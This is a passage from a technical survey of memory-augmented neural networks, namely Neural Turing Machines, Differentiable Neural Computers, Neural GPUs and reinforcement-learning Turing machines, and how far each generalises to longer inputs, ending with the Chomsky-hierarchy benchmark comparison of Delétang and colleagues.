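4. At each output step, read the cell under the head, output its content and move on by one cell.

The head returns in step 3 by content search and makes single moves by shifting from its previous position. The program does not depend on the length of the string, but the 128 cells set an upper limit, because on a longer string the head wraps around and overwrites the first vectors.

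On a string of 120 vectors, the network output one vector twice, which pushed everything after it back by one place. The memory can hold 120 vectors, so a lack of space did not cause the error. The repetition greatly lowers measured accuracy, although the output looks close to a correct copy. The evidence is a few printed examples at each length, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

In the repeat-copy task, the network also received the number of copies to make and had to output an end marker after the last one. The NTM reused the copy program and sent its head back to the start after each pass. It made almost no mistakes on strings of doubled length. When the number of repeats doubled, it still copied fairly accurately but produced an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues attribute this to the format of the repeat number, which entered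 the network as a single value scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so values outside the training range may have been meaningless to the controller.

In the associative recall task, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors between delimiters. It then receives one of the items again and must output the one that followed it. At each delimiter, the controller wrote a compressed version of the item it had just read to memory. For the query, it computed the same compressed version, searched the memory for it and shifted by one cell to reach the next item. The NTM learned the task within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not fully learned it after a million. At 15 items, the NTM with a feedforward controller still had an average loss below 1 bit per sequence, equivalent to giving the whole correct answer a probability above one half.

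In priority sort, the network read 20 vectors, each with a random priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 highest-priority vectors in order of priority. It wrote each vector to a location that was an almost linear function of the vector's priority, then read the locations in sequence. Every input had 20 vectors, so the experiment did not test longer lists. A fixed linear map would put more vectors from a longer list into the same stretch of memory, so the map would probably need to change.

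### Later tests of the same machine

Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the original design on copying, with the same memory and range of 1 to 20 vectors. To keep training and test strings apart, he trained only on strings in which the number of 1s was not exactly half of all the bits, and tested only on strings in which it was. Out of 10,000 test strings at each length, the network made no errors at lengths 10, 20 and 30, and got 13 strings wrong at length 50 and 36 at length 120, always by a single bit. So the architecture does not inevitably produce the duplicated vector seen in 2014.

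His repeat copy results are stranger. After training on up to 10 vectors and 10 repeats, the network got the following numbers of strings wrong out of 10,000.

| Length | Repeats | Strings with at least one wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 78 |
| 20 | 20 | 104 |
| 10 | 20 | 4,418 |

Doubling both numbers caused far fewer errors than doubling the repeats alone, which is hard to explain if the errors came simply from the repeat count going out of range. The report covers one set of trained weights for each task, so it shows what an NTM can do after a good training run but not how common such runs are.

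Deleu and Dureau (2016), in *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, trained an NTM with a feedforward controller to recognize Dyck-1. The training strings had fewer than 12 brackets, and the incorrect ones had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. The network hardly wrote anything to memory. It moved its read head one way for an opening bracket and the other way for a closing one, using the head's position as a counter. It also kept track of whether a closing bracket had come too early. Recognition stayed perfect on strings about 20 times longer than those in training, while the best of eight LSTM sizes managed about twice the training length.

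Deleu and Dureau describe this as a stack, but recognizing Dyck-1 takes only a counter, and the experiment does not show whether an NTM could learn to store several kinds of bracket. Performance fell slightly beyond about 240 brackets. They suspect that the head ran out of cells, but that seems doubtful. The head needs only as many cells as the brackets nest deep, and a random correct string of 240 brackets nests only about 18 deep on average, far short of the memory's 128 cells. A slow drift in the head's position is at least as likely.

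### Unstable training

These successes were hard to reproduce at first. The 2014 paper came without code and doesn't specify how to initialize the memory, the heads and the previous reading. Suzgun and colleagues give a more general reason, the many ways the NTM can address its memory at each step. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) surveyed seven public implementations and found three whose gradients sometimes became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0), which ends training.

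Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, trace the NaN errors to the sharpening step. Suppose a head has spread evenly over 128 cells, so that each weight is $2^{-7}$, and the controller sets an exponent of 22. Each power is then $2^{-154}$, which is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit number, $2^{-149}$. The computer rounds every term to 0, and the formula divides 0 by 0. Collier and Beel had avoided this by clipping the controller's outputs to between −20 and 20. Faria and Candido Junior instead compute the same quantity through logarithms,

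$$w_t(i) = \exp\Big(\gamma_t \log \tilde w_t(i) - \log \sum_j \exp\big(\gamma_t \log \tilde w_t(j)\big)\Big),$$

and take the largest term out of the sum before computing it, so that at least one term never rounds to 0.

Collier and Beel found that the starting content of the memory also matters. They compared three methods, with ten training runs each: setting every number to $10^{-6}$, learning the starting values by gradient descent, and drawing them at random. Constant values worked best on all three tasks.

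| Task | Speed of constant over learned values | Speed of constant over random values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times | Random values never led to a solution in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times | 1.35 times |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times | 5.3 times |

Five of the seven public implementations had used random values, which may explain part of the NTM's reputation for instability. However, Collier and Beel trained and tested on the same ranges of lengths, so their work shows how to make an NTM learn but not how well it generalises to longer inputs.

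The heads' starting positions can also directly affect how a network handles longer inputs. Collier and Beel let the network learn these positions, which takes one number per cell, so a network trained with 128 cells has no starting weight for a 129th. Faria and Candido Junior start every head on the first cell, which works with a memory of any size.

On state tracking, memorisation and basic arithmetic tasks, the repaired NTM generalised consistently to strings much longer than those in training. Faria and Candido Junior found that a simplified version, the P-NTM, did about as well, although it cannot search memory by content and moves its heads according to the current input alone. It can also process a string in parallel, which makes it up to ten times faster. A network with separate read and write heads can copy a string without searching by content. The read head stays on the first cell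 while the write head moves along, then starts moving when the input ends.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne et al., 2016) introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) to remove three drawbacks of the NTM. The NTM cannot prevent two stored blocks from overlapping, free a cell for later use, or recover the order of its writes once the write head jumps. The DNC keeps the search by content and the erase-then-add write, but replaces the shifts with one mechanism that finds free cells and another that records the order of writes.

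To find free cells, the DNC keeps a usage number $u_t[i]$ between 0 and 1 for each cell. Usage rises when the write head writes to the cell. After a read, the controller can lower it again through a "free gate" $f_t$:

$$u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1} \odot w^w_{t-1}\big) \odot \psi_t, \qquad \psi_t = \prod_{\text{read heads}} \big(1 - f_t\,w^r_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $w^w$ and $w^r$ are the weightings of the write head and a read head, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The DNC then sorts the cells from least to most used and gives each a share of the write head's weighting, with the largest share going to the least used. A cell's share is its unused part times the usages of all the cells before it. If three cells have usages of 0.2, 0.9 and 1, their shares are 0.8, $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ and 0. The sorting makes the function jump wherever the order changes, and Graves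 and colleagues ignored these jumps when computing the gradient, without apparent harm. The write head can use these shares, search by content, or write nothing.

To record the order, the DNC keeps an $N \times N$ link matrix $L_t$. The entry $L_t[i,j]$ is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to cell $i$ right after cell $j$:

$$L_t[i,j] = \big(1 - w^w_t[i] - w^w_t[j]\big)\,L_{t-1}[i,j] + w^w_t[i]\,p_{t-1}[j],$$

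where $p_{t-1}$ marks the cell most recently written. Suppose the write head goes to cell 5, then 2, then 7. The entries $L[2,5]$ and $L[7,2]$ become 1. If a read head is on cell 5, multiplying its weighting by $L$ moves it to cell 2, and multiplying again moves it to cell 7. Multiplying by the transposed matrix moves it back. At each step, a read head mixes three options: forwards, backwards, or search by content.

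In one experiment, a DNC with only 10 cells copied ten short strings one after another, 50 vectors in all, by freeing each cell as soon as it had read it. In another, DNCs learned to copy strings of 1 to 100 vectors, and those without the link matrix could not easily solve the task. Graves and colleagues (2016) measured the errors at the training lengths. In the larger tests, the network received a random graph as a list of triples, each giving two nodes and the edge that joins them, and then had to follow a path through the graph. After training on random graphs, it followed seven-step routes on a map of the London Underground with 98.8% accuracy, and found the shortest path in 55.3% of four-step cases. LSTMs did not get past the first, easiest stage of the same training. These tests show that a DNC can handle new graphs, which is different from handling longer inputs.

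The closest the researchers came to testing the DNC on longer inputs was changing the size of its memory. They trained it on graph paths with 256 memory cells, then varied the number of cells and triples without retraining. The network stored one triple per cell and used whatever memory it had, so they concluded that a trained DNC can use a larger memory than it was trained with. They also found that, on every task except question answering, training had to start with easy examples and make them harder in stages.

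### Three faults in the DNC

Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, examined the activity inside trained DNCs and found a fault in each of the three memory addressing methods.

Content-based search compares the key with the whole cell, including the data to be retrieved, which the network does not yet know. For example, each cell might hold a label in its first two numbers and data in its last two. If the network searches for the label (1, 0) with the key (1, 0, 0, 0), the right cell, (1, 0, 2, 2), has a similarity of only 0.33 because its data make its vector longer, while a wrong cell, (1, 1, 0, 0), has a similarity of 0.71. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask, here (1, 1, 0, 0), and multiply both the key and the cells by it. The right cell then scores 1, and the wrong one stays at 0.71.

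The free gate lowers a cell's usage but doesn't erase its content, so a later search can find data that the network has already discarded. If the network labels the start of every string in the same way, a search for the start of the second string matches both starts equally well. Multiplying the memory by $\psi_t$ as well fixes this by erasing each cell as the DNC frees it.

The links also blur, because every imprecise write adds noise to the link matrix. Reading a string multiplies the head's weighting by this matrix once per symbol, so the errors compound. The fix is to apply the NTM's sharpening step, which the DNC had dropped, to the forward and backward weightings.

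In a repeated copy test, the DNC had to store and reproduce 2 to 14 strings of up to 8 vectors with only 16 cells. The original DNC failed, and its outputs became blurry as the sequence went on. With wiping and sharper links, the network reached zero error. Without the sharpening, it hardly used its links and relied on searching by content. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that it searched with a learned counter as the key, a method that would need new counter values for longer strings.

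On bAbI, a set of generated stories with questions, masking and wiping lowered the DNC's average error from 16.9% to 9.5%, but adding the sharper links raised it to 11.0%. These averages are well above the 3.8% that the 2016 paper reports for its best network, which shows how much DNCs vary from run to run. All these tests used inputs of the same lengths as in training, so none measures length generalisation.

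### How far the successors generalise

In *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, Ofner and Kern (2021) trained DNCs with 50 memory cells on inputs of 5 to 15 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 100 symbols. They then replaced the memory with one of 500 cells, without retraining, and tested on inputs of up to 1,000 symbols. The table gives the greatest input length at which the median accuracy of ten runs was above 95%, first with 50 cells and then with 500.

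| Task | Standard DNC with LSTM controller | DNC with feedforward controller | DNC with constrained LSTM controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17 / 10 | 41 / 0 | 39 / 150 |
| Sort | 23 / 10 | 39 / 0 | 48 / 15 |
| Add two binary sequences, position by position | 40 / 60 | 43 / 0 | 41 / 400 |

The standard DNC barely copied beyond its training range, though its 50 cells could have held strings three times as long. It did worse with more memory, which conflicts with the conclusion that Graves and colleagues drew from the graph task in 2016. Part of the reason may be that with 500 cells, the correct cell must outweigh about ten times as many wrong ones. The best runs did generalise with the larger memory on copying and adding, so the design can generalise, but training seldom finds such a solution.

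The constrained controller squeezes its cell state into the range from −1 to 1, and its training adds a small penalty if its states never come close to earlier ones. Ofner and Kern wanted to encourage loops, in which the controller returns to the same few states for each symbol. On copying, the runs that generalised usually had such loops. The feedforward controller, which has no state that could drift, copied best with 50 cells, but its methods failed when the memory grew. On sorting with 500 cells, the constrained controller was still about 90% accurate on inputs of nearly 500 symbols, just short of the threshold. On some tasks, such as rotating a string by half its length, no version generalised beyond the training range.

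In a much harder test, *Using Multi-task and Transfer Learning to Solve Working Memory Tasks* (Jayram, Kornuta and colleagues, 2018) trained networks on strings of 3 to 20 eight-bit vectors and tested them on strings of 1,000, with a memory large enough to hold them. The five tasks included recalling a string in order, recalling it in reverse and comparing two strings. An LSTM, an NTM and a DNC all did far worse than a small network that Jayram and colleagues designed for these tasks.

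In this network, one controller reads the string into memory and a second one produces the answer. Each has only five hidden units, fewer than the eight bits of a single input vector, so neither can store the string in its own state. The heads can only shift and sharpen, and cannot search by content. For reversal, the designers start the second controller's read head where the first one's write head stopped, so it does not have to find that position. The network has fewer than 2,000 weights.

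How the network stored the vectors mattered as much as how its heads moved. Jayram and colleagues first trained the network to recall strings in order, and it did so perfectly at length 1,000. They then kept the first controller fixed and trained a new second controller to reverse the string, but this failed completely. What the first controller wrote for each vector depended slightly on the vectors before it, which a controller can correct for when reading from the beginning but not from the end. Training the first controller on both orders at once removed the dependence.

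Training time also mattered. At a training loss of 0.01, the networks were perfect on strings of 64 vectors, three times the training range, but some still failed at much greater lengths. Jayram and colleagues therefore kept training until the loss fell to 0.00001. The loss of one network, trained only on reversal, never fell below about 0.01. That network reversed every string of up to 500 vectors correctly but made errors on longer ones, and at 1,000 vectors its accuracy was at most 92%.

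## Tasks that need more than one step per symbol

The networks in the previous sections take a fixed number of steps for each input symbol. Delétang and colleagues' Tape-RNN, for example, gets at most two extra computing steps per symbol. That is plenty for copying and reversing, where the difficulty is storing the symbols and retrieving them. Other tasks can require more steps than a network gets, even when it has enough memory.

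Multiplication is the usual example. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two $n$-digit numbers need $n^2$ digit products, which must then be added up. Two 20-bit numbers need 400 products, or ten per input symbol. Two 2,000-bit numbers need 4 million, or 1,000 per symbol. A network that computes ten products per symbol can compute all the products for the 20-bit numbers but only 1% of those for the 2,000-bit numbers.

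Soft memory complicates the count, because a Neural Turing Machine accesses every cell at every step. But it applies the same few instructions to all the cells, so it cannot multiply a different pair of digits in each one. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) therefore lists the Neural Turing Machine as taking a number of steps proportional to $n$.

### Multiplying digit by digit

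Harvey and van der Hoeven published a multiplication method that takes about $n \log n$ steps, fewer than the school method, and in September 2026 OpenAI's AI found one that takes fewer still. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls the new method "galactic", meaning its constant factors are too large for it to be useful at any practical size. When Harvey and van der Hoeven wrote, nobody had proved that multiplication takes more than linear time, so a method fast enough for a network with a fixed number of steps per symbol had not been ruled out.

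Theory does rule it out if the network has to answer while it reads. Fischer and Stockmeyer, in *Fast On-line Integer Multiplication*, define on-line multiplication as follows: the machine receives both numbers lowest digit first, and must write digit $j$ of the product before it reads digit $j+1$ of the factors. In binary, with positions numbered from 0, digit $k$ of the product is

$$z_k = \Big(c_k + \sum_{i=0}^{k} x_i\,y_{k-i}\Big) \bmod 2,$$

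where $c_k$ is the carry from the lower positions. Each new digit therefore depends on all the digits read so far, with the oldest digits of one number paired with the newest of the other.

Paterson, Fischer and Meyer (1974), in *An Improved Overlap Argument for On-line Multiplication*, proved that a Turing machine with any fixed number of tapes needs at least $cN\log N$ steps on average to multiply two $N$-digit binary numbers on-line, where $c$ is a positive constant that may be smaller for machines with more tapes. That is at least $c \log N$ steps per digit, which exceeds any fixed number when $N$ is large enough, so no such machine can multiply on-line in real time.

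An overlap argument is based on counting how often the heads return to old cells. If the computation is split into two halves, the digits written in the second half depend on those read in the first, so the heads must return to many cells they last visited in the first half. The same holds when each half is split in two, and so on for about $\log_2 N$ levels. Each level requires a number of return visits proportional to $N$, and no visit counts at two levels.

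The theorem covers exact tapes and answers produced at the rate the input is read, so it does not cover a Tape-RNN that reads the whole input and then computes for $2\ell$ steps. To multiply, such a network would need a linear-time method, and gradient descent would have to find it. None of the networks that Delétang and colleagues compared learned binary multiplication.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, gave a network more computation by updating all of its memory in parallel. The Neural GPU has no separate controller. It writes the whole input into memory at the start, one symbol per position, and then updates every cell at once, $n$ times for an input of $n$ symbols. The amount of work therefore grows as $n^2$, while the number of weights stays the same.

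The memory is a grid 4 cells wide and $n$ cells long, with 24 numbers in each cell. The update is a gated recurrent unit whose matrix products become convolutions:

$$s \to u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(U * (r \odot s) + B\big),$$

$$u = \sigma(U' * s + B'), \qquad r = \sigma(U'' * s + B'').$$

Here $s$ is the whole memory, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $*$ is the convolution, which computes each cell's new value from the old values in the three-by-three block of cells around it. The gate $u$ sets how much of its old value a cell keeps, and $r$ sets how much of the old value enters the new one. The same weights apply at every position. Information can travel two cells per round, because each round consists of two such updates, each with its own weights.

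Two $d$-bit numbers and the sign between them make an input of length $n = 2d+1$. To add 5 and 14, the network receives 1010+0111, lowest digit first, and must output 11001, which is 19. The matching digits of the two numbers are $d+1$ cells apart, and $n$ rounds are enough for the network to bring them together. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the design to a cellular automaton, a row of simple cells that update simultaneously based on their neighbours. Cellular automata can multiply two numbers of equal length in a number of rounds proportional to that length.

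The network trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples of each length, and moved on to longer numbers only when it did well on shorter ones. The table gives the percentage of answers with every bit correct. The LSTM baseline had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at any part of the input while writing the answer.

| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack-RNN | LSTM with attention |
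|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 25 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100 | – | 0 |
| | 25, 200 and 2,000 | 100 | – | 0 |

In the best of 729 runs, the Stack-RNN added numbers five times longer than those in training, with some errors, and failed completely at ten times the training length. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it with its original code rather than their own training methods, which may explain part of its gap with the Neural GPU. The LSTM did not even fit the training data for multiplication, although it had about 200,000 weights compared with the Neural GPU's 30,000.

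The Neural GPU also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate strings and to sort bits. After training on sequences of up to 41 symbols, it made no errors on any test, including the longest, which had 4,001 symbols.

### How many runs succeed

The perfect scores describe the best runs. For each task, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks, one for each combination of three values for each of six training settings. Usually only a few worked without error on 2,000-bit numbers, though many more worked on 200-bit numbers. Almost all the multiplication runs fitted the training data, so the fit did not show which networks would work on long numbers. Averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect generalisation on the binary tasks.

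Dropout, which sets a random share of the values to zero during training, was necessary for multiplication at 2,000 bits. A second training method used several sets of weights in turn, often six, and gradually pulled them together into one. Without it, the 24-number network had trouble even fitting the training data for multiplication.

In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made the Neural GPU more reliable. They replaced tanh and the sigmoid with piecewise linear versions that reach their limits exactly, and added a small penalty for units that get stuck at those limits. They also added gates that copy a value from the neighbouring cell, so data can move along the memory as easily as it stays in place. The new network got 99% of bits right on 200-bit multiplication after about 800 training steps in all five runs. With the smooth functions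 restored, it still fitted the training data easily but generalised poorly to 200-bit numbers.

At 2,000 bits, all five networks got more than 90% of the bits right, and two got more than 99%. Freivalds and Liepins claim in their introduction that every network had less than 1% error at this length, but their results do not support this. The error rate was higher for whole answers, and even the best network got 19 of 1,024 wrong. Most of the networks made a few errors even on short numbers, sometimes on ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins conclude that a network has inferred an algorithm only if it works without error on inputs of any length, and that their networks did not meet this standard.

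Price and colleagues measured the success rate more systematically by training about 15 networks with different random seeds on each of 13 tasks. They counted a network as successful if it got more than 99% of the answers entirely right. With 24 numbers per cell, 70% of the networks succeeded on the training data and 41% on much longer inputs. With 256 numbers per cell, 100% succeeded on the training data but only 53% on the longer inputs.

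Decimal multiplication had defeated Kaiser and Sutskever. Price and colleagues solved it by training the same network on multiplication in smaller bases first.

| Bases in training order | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| 2, 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

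The largest network could fit the decimal training data without the smaller bases, but it did not generalise to longer numbers. Freivalds and Liepins got around the problem differently, by writing each decimal digit as four bits. They trained five networks on products of two 5-digit numbers, and two of them got more than 99% of the output right on products of two 50-digit numbers.

### Carries that random tests miss

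Some networks that pass 99% of random tests on long numbers still fail on particular kinds of input. Price and colleagues found that a typical network trained on binary addition breaks down when a carry has to travel more than about 20 places, as it does in

$$0111\ldots111 + 0000\ldots001 = 1000\ldots000.$$

Random tests almost never contain such a sum. A carry starts at a place where both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4. It travels through the next place if exactly one of the two bits there is 1, which has probability 1/2. The chance that a carry starts at a given place and travels through at least $k$ more is therefore

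$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

For $k = 20$, this is about one in 4 million. Such a carry could start at 80 places in a sum of two 100-bit numbers, so about one random sum in 50,000 contains one. For 2,000-bit numbers, about one sum in 2,000 does. A network that failed on every carry of this length would still get 99.95% of random 2,000-bit sums right, and would probably get a perfect score on a test with a few hundred sums. The 100% that Kaiser and Sutskever report for 2,000-bit addition therefore does not rule out this weakness.

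In decimal addition, a carry continues only where the two digits add up to 9, which has probability 1/10, so long carries are even rarer and most networks became unreliable after six digits. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal networks with different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. If the upper part of this distribution continues the same trend, finding a network that can carry across 1,000 digits would take roughly 200 million runs.

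Including sums with long carries in the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so a carry could travel at most 20 places. After this training, the networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30, so they failed to generalise to longer carries, just as other networks fail to generalise to longer strings.

Lack of time does not explain these failures, since information can cross the whole memory in the available rounds. Once the digits of two numbers are lined up, a finite automaton with two states, carry and no carry, can add them. When Price and colleagues lined up the digits in the input, more networks learned addition, but fewer learned multiplication. A plausible explanation is that random sums favor a rule that looks at only a limited number of lower digits, since this gives the right answer to nearly all such sums.

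Multiplication networks failed on other unusual inputs. A decimal network with less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit numbers computed 2 × 2 correctly, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, the answer contained a block of stray digits. It got 3 × 5 right with the same padding. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded single digits. A random 100-digit number starts with 99 zeros with probability $10^{-99}$, so random tests effectively never include such a case. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks removes these errors, but it does not help with long carries, on which all the networks failed.

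### A machine that chooses its own number of steps

The Neural GPU runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) describes a network that controls how long it computes. Its controller works with an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, it moves the heads on the first two tapes one cell left, one cell right or not at all, and either writes an output symbol or waits. With unlimited steps and memory, such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can.

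The moves are all-or-nothing, so the heads do not blur, and a step costs the same however long the tape is. But a discrete move gives backpropagation no gradient to follow. Zaremba and Sutskever used backpropagation only for what the machine writes, and trained the moves with the Reinforce algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning. The machine picks its moves at random according to its current probabilities $p$, and receives a reward $r_t$ whenever it outputs a symbol, equal to the log probability it gave to the correct one. The gradient of the expected total reward $J$ is

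$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}) \cdot \sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the move at step $t$. Sequences of moves that earn more than others become more likely.

This estimate is very noisy because it relies on a single total reward for a long series of moves. To reverse a string of 20 symbols, the machine has to move its input head to the end and back, which takes about 40 steps. With three head moves and two output choices at each step, there are about $10^{31}$ possible sequences, and very few of them give the right answer. Zaremba and Sutskever reduced the noise by training another LSTM to predict the reward and subtracting its prediction. They also had to start with short strings and lengthen them gradually, because otherwise the machine could not solve strings longer than about five symbols.

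| Task | LSTM controller | Controller with a direct copying path |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Solved | Solved |
| Output each tripled symbol once | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse, moving freely on the input | Failed | Solved |
| Reverse, moving only forward on the input | Failed | Solved |
| Copy two or three times | Failed | Solved |

The copying path can send an input symbol straight to the memory or the output, so the controller does not have to store it. This suits tasks that only rearrange symbols, but Zaremba and Sutskever consider the machine's need for the path a drawback. Sorting and long addition in base 3 were too difficult for the machine. It scored reasonably well on sorting, but it kept much of the information in the controller and used an improvised method. Each task was either solved in fewer than 20,000 weight updates or remained unsolved however long training continued. *Enhancing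 Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same all-or-nothing pattern for a different reinforcement learner.

Letting the machine run until it chose to answer was unstable and took too much computation, so Zaremba and Sutskever capped the total number of steps. Once the number of steps left equaled the number of symbols left to write, the machine had to write one at every step. Within the cap, it learned when to wait. When it could move only forward on the input, it stored the whole string before writing any output, then read it back from memory in reverse.

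None of the solved tasks takes more than linear time, so none required the machine's main advantage over networks with a fixed number of steps. A follow-up, *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), replaced Reinforce with a version of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each move, and again let the model decide when to write its output. A year later, Price and colleagues wrote that such models could in principle learn the right running time, but nobody had trained one to do long multiplication. Other networks have learned exact multiplication from records of each step of the procedure, so they did not have to search for the right moves.

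## Fifteen tasks across the Chomsky hierarchy: the main comparison

The networks described so far were tested on different tasks, with different training lengths and scoring methods, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of memory adds. Delétang and colleagues (ICLR 2023) trained a plain RNN, an LSTM, a Stack-RNN, a Tape-RNN and a Transformer on the same fifteen tasks under one procedure. They wanted to know whether a task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks will still work on longer inputs.

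The main comparison in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* uses 6,300 of the paper's 20,910 trained networks, or 420 for each of the 15 tasks. Each task has 30 RNNs, 30 LSTMs and 30 Stack-RNNs, trained with three learning rates and ten random starts. It also has 150 Transformers, because the paper tests five ways of encoding positions, and 180 Tape-RNNs. The other 14,610 networks belong to side experiments.

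Each recurrent network had one layer of 256 units. Training took a million steps, each on 128 newly drawn strings of 1 to 40 symbols. After the input, the network read one blank for each symbol of the answer and had to output the answer in those positions. The scores below are per-symbol accuracies on strings of 41 to 500 symbols for the best run of each kind of network. A score of at least 90% counts as solving the task.

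### The tasks

Numbers in the binary tasks start with the lowest digit, so 011 is 6.

| Level | Task | Required answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Even Pairs | Is the total number of *ab*s and *ba*s even? | *aabba* → yes |
| | Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | Value modulo 5, no brackets | 1+2−4 → 4 |
| | Parity Check | Is the number of *b*s even? | *aaabba* → yes |
| | Cycle Navigation | Final place on a ring of five | stay, +1, stay, −1, +1, +1 → 2 |
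| Deterministic context-free | Stack Manipulation | The stack after some pushes and pops, top first | *abbaa*, pop, push *a*, pop → *abba* |
| | Reverse String | The string backwards | *aabba* → *abbaa* |
| | Modular Arithmetic | Value modulo 5, with brackets | −(1−2)·(4−3·(−2)) → 0 |
| | Solve Equation | The unknown $z$, modulo 5 | 2·($z$−1) = 4 → 3 |
| Context-sensitive | Duplicate String | The string twice | *abaab* → *abaababaab* |
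| | Missing Duplicate | The hidden symbol in a doubled string | *ab_aba* → *a* |
| | Odds First | Symbols in odd places, then those in even places | *aaabaa* → *aaaaba* |
| | Binary Addition | The sum | 011+11 → 1001 |
| | Binary Multiplication | The product | 011×11 → 01001 |
| | Compute Sqrt | The square root, rounded down | 10011 → 101 |
| | Bucket Sort | The digits 0 to 4 in order | 421302214 → 011222344 |

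Delétang and colleagues place each task at the level of the simplest machine that can compute the answer. In Even Pairs, the task is to decide whether a string switches between *a* and *b* an even number of times. A finite automaton can do this without counting the switches, because their number is even exactly when the first and last letters match.

A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy can depend on how the task presents its input. In 011+11, the network needs the first digit of each number to write the first digit of the sum. After a stack stores the first number, that number's last digit is on top, so one stack is not enough. Joulin and Mikolov's network learned to add with the digits in the usual order, but it had several stacks.

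### The scores

The table gives each network's best score in per cent. Bold marks the tasks it solved.

| Task | Guessing | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 50 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **96.4** |
| Modular Arithmetic (Simple) | 20 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | 24.2 |
| Parity Check | 50 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | 52.0 |
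| Cycle Navigation | 20 | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | 61.9 |
| Stack Manipulation | 50 | 56.0 | 59.1 | **100** | **100** | 57.5 |
| Reverse String | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | **100** | **100** | 62.3 |
| Modular Arithmetic | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | **96.1** | **95.4** | 32.5 |
| Solve Equation | 20 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Duplicate String | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | **100** | 52.8 |
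| Missing Duplicate | 50 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 | **100** | 56.4 |
| Odds First | 50 | 51.0 | 55.6 | 51.9 | **100** | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | **100** | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Compute Sqrt | 50 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| Bucket Sort | 20 | 27.9 | **99.3** | 78.1 | 70.7 | **91.9** |

The recurrent networks' results mostly matched the hierarchy. The plain RNN solved only the four regular tasks. The Stack-RNN also solved three of the four deterministic context-free tasks, and the Tape-RNN solved all of these and four context-sensitive tasks.

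On the tasks where guessing earns 50%, the failures stayed fairly close to it, with no score above 62.3%. Where guessing earns 20%, some went much higher without reaching 90%, such as the Stack-RNN's 78.1% on Bucket Sort. Even a score of about 60% on a binary task need not mean that a network can handle longer strings. If a network got 40 symbols of every reversed string right and guessed the rest, its score over the test lengths would be

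$$\frac{1}{460}\sum_{n=41}^{500}\frac{40+\tfrac12(n-40)}{n} \approx 0.609.$$

This equals the LSTM's 60.9% on Reverse String. The LSTM may have made its mistakes differently, but it scored no better than a network that never generalized beyond the training range.

The Transformer's results do not fit the hierarchy. It failed three of the four regular tasks but solved Bucket Sort. Delétang and colleagues attribute most of its failures to positions that did not occur in training.

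### Where the hierarchy and the scores disagree

**Solve Equation.** No network solved equations, although the task sits at the same level of the hierarchy as bracketed arithmetic. The right-hand side comes last, so a network has to work out the left-hand side for all five values of $z$ and then pick the value that gives a match. Delétang and colleagues regard this as a task for a nondeterministic controller, but a deterministic one needs only slightly more memory. An expression that contains $z$ once reduces to $az+b$ modulo 5, and there are only 25 possible pairs of $a$ and $b$. A stack can store these pairs just as it stores single results, so the task's level in the hierarchy does not explain the failure.

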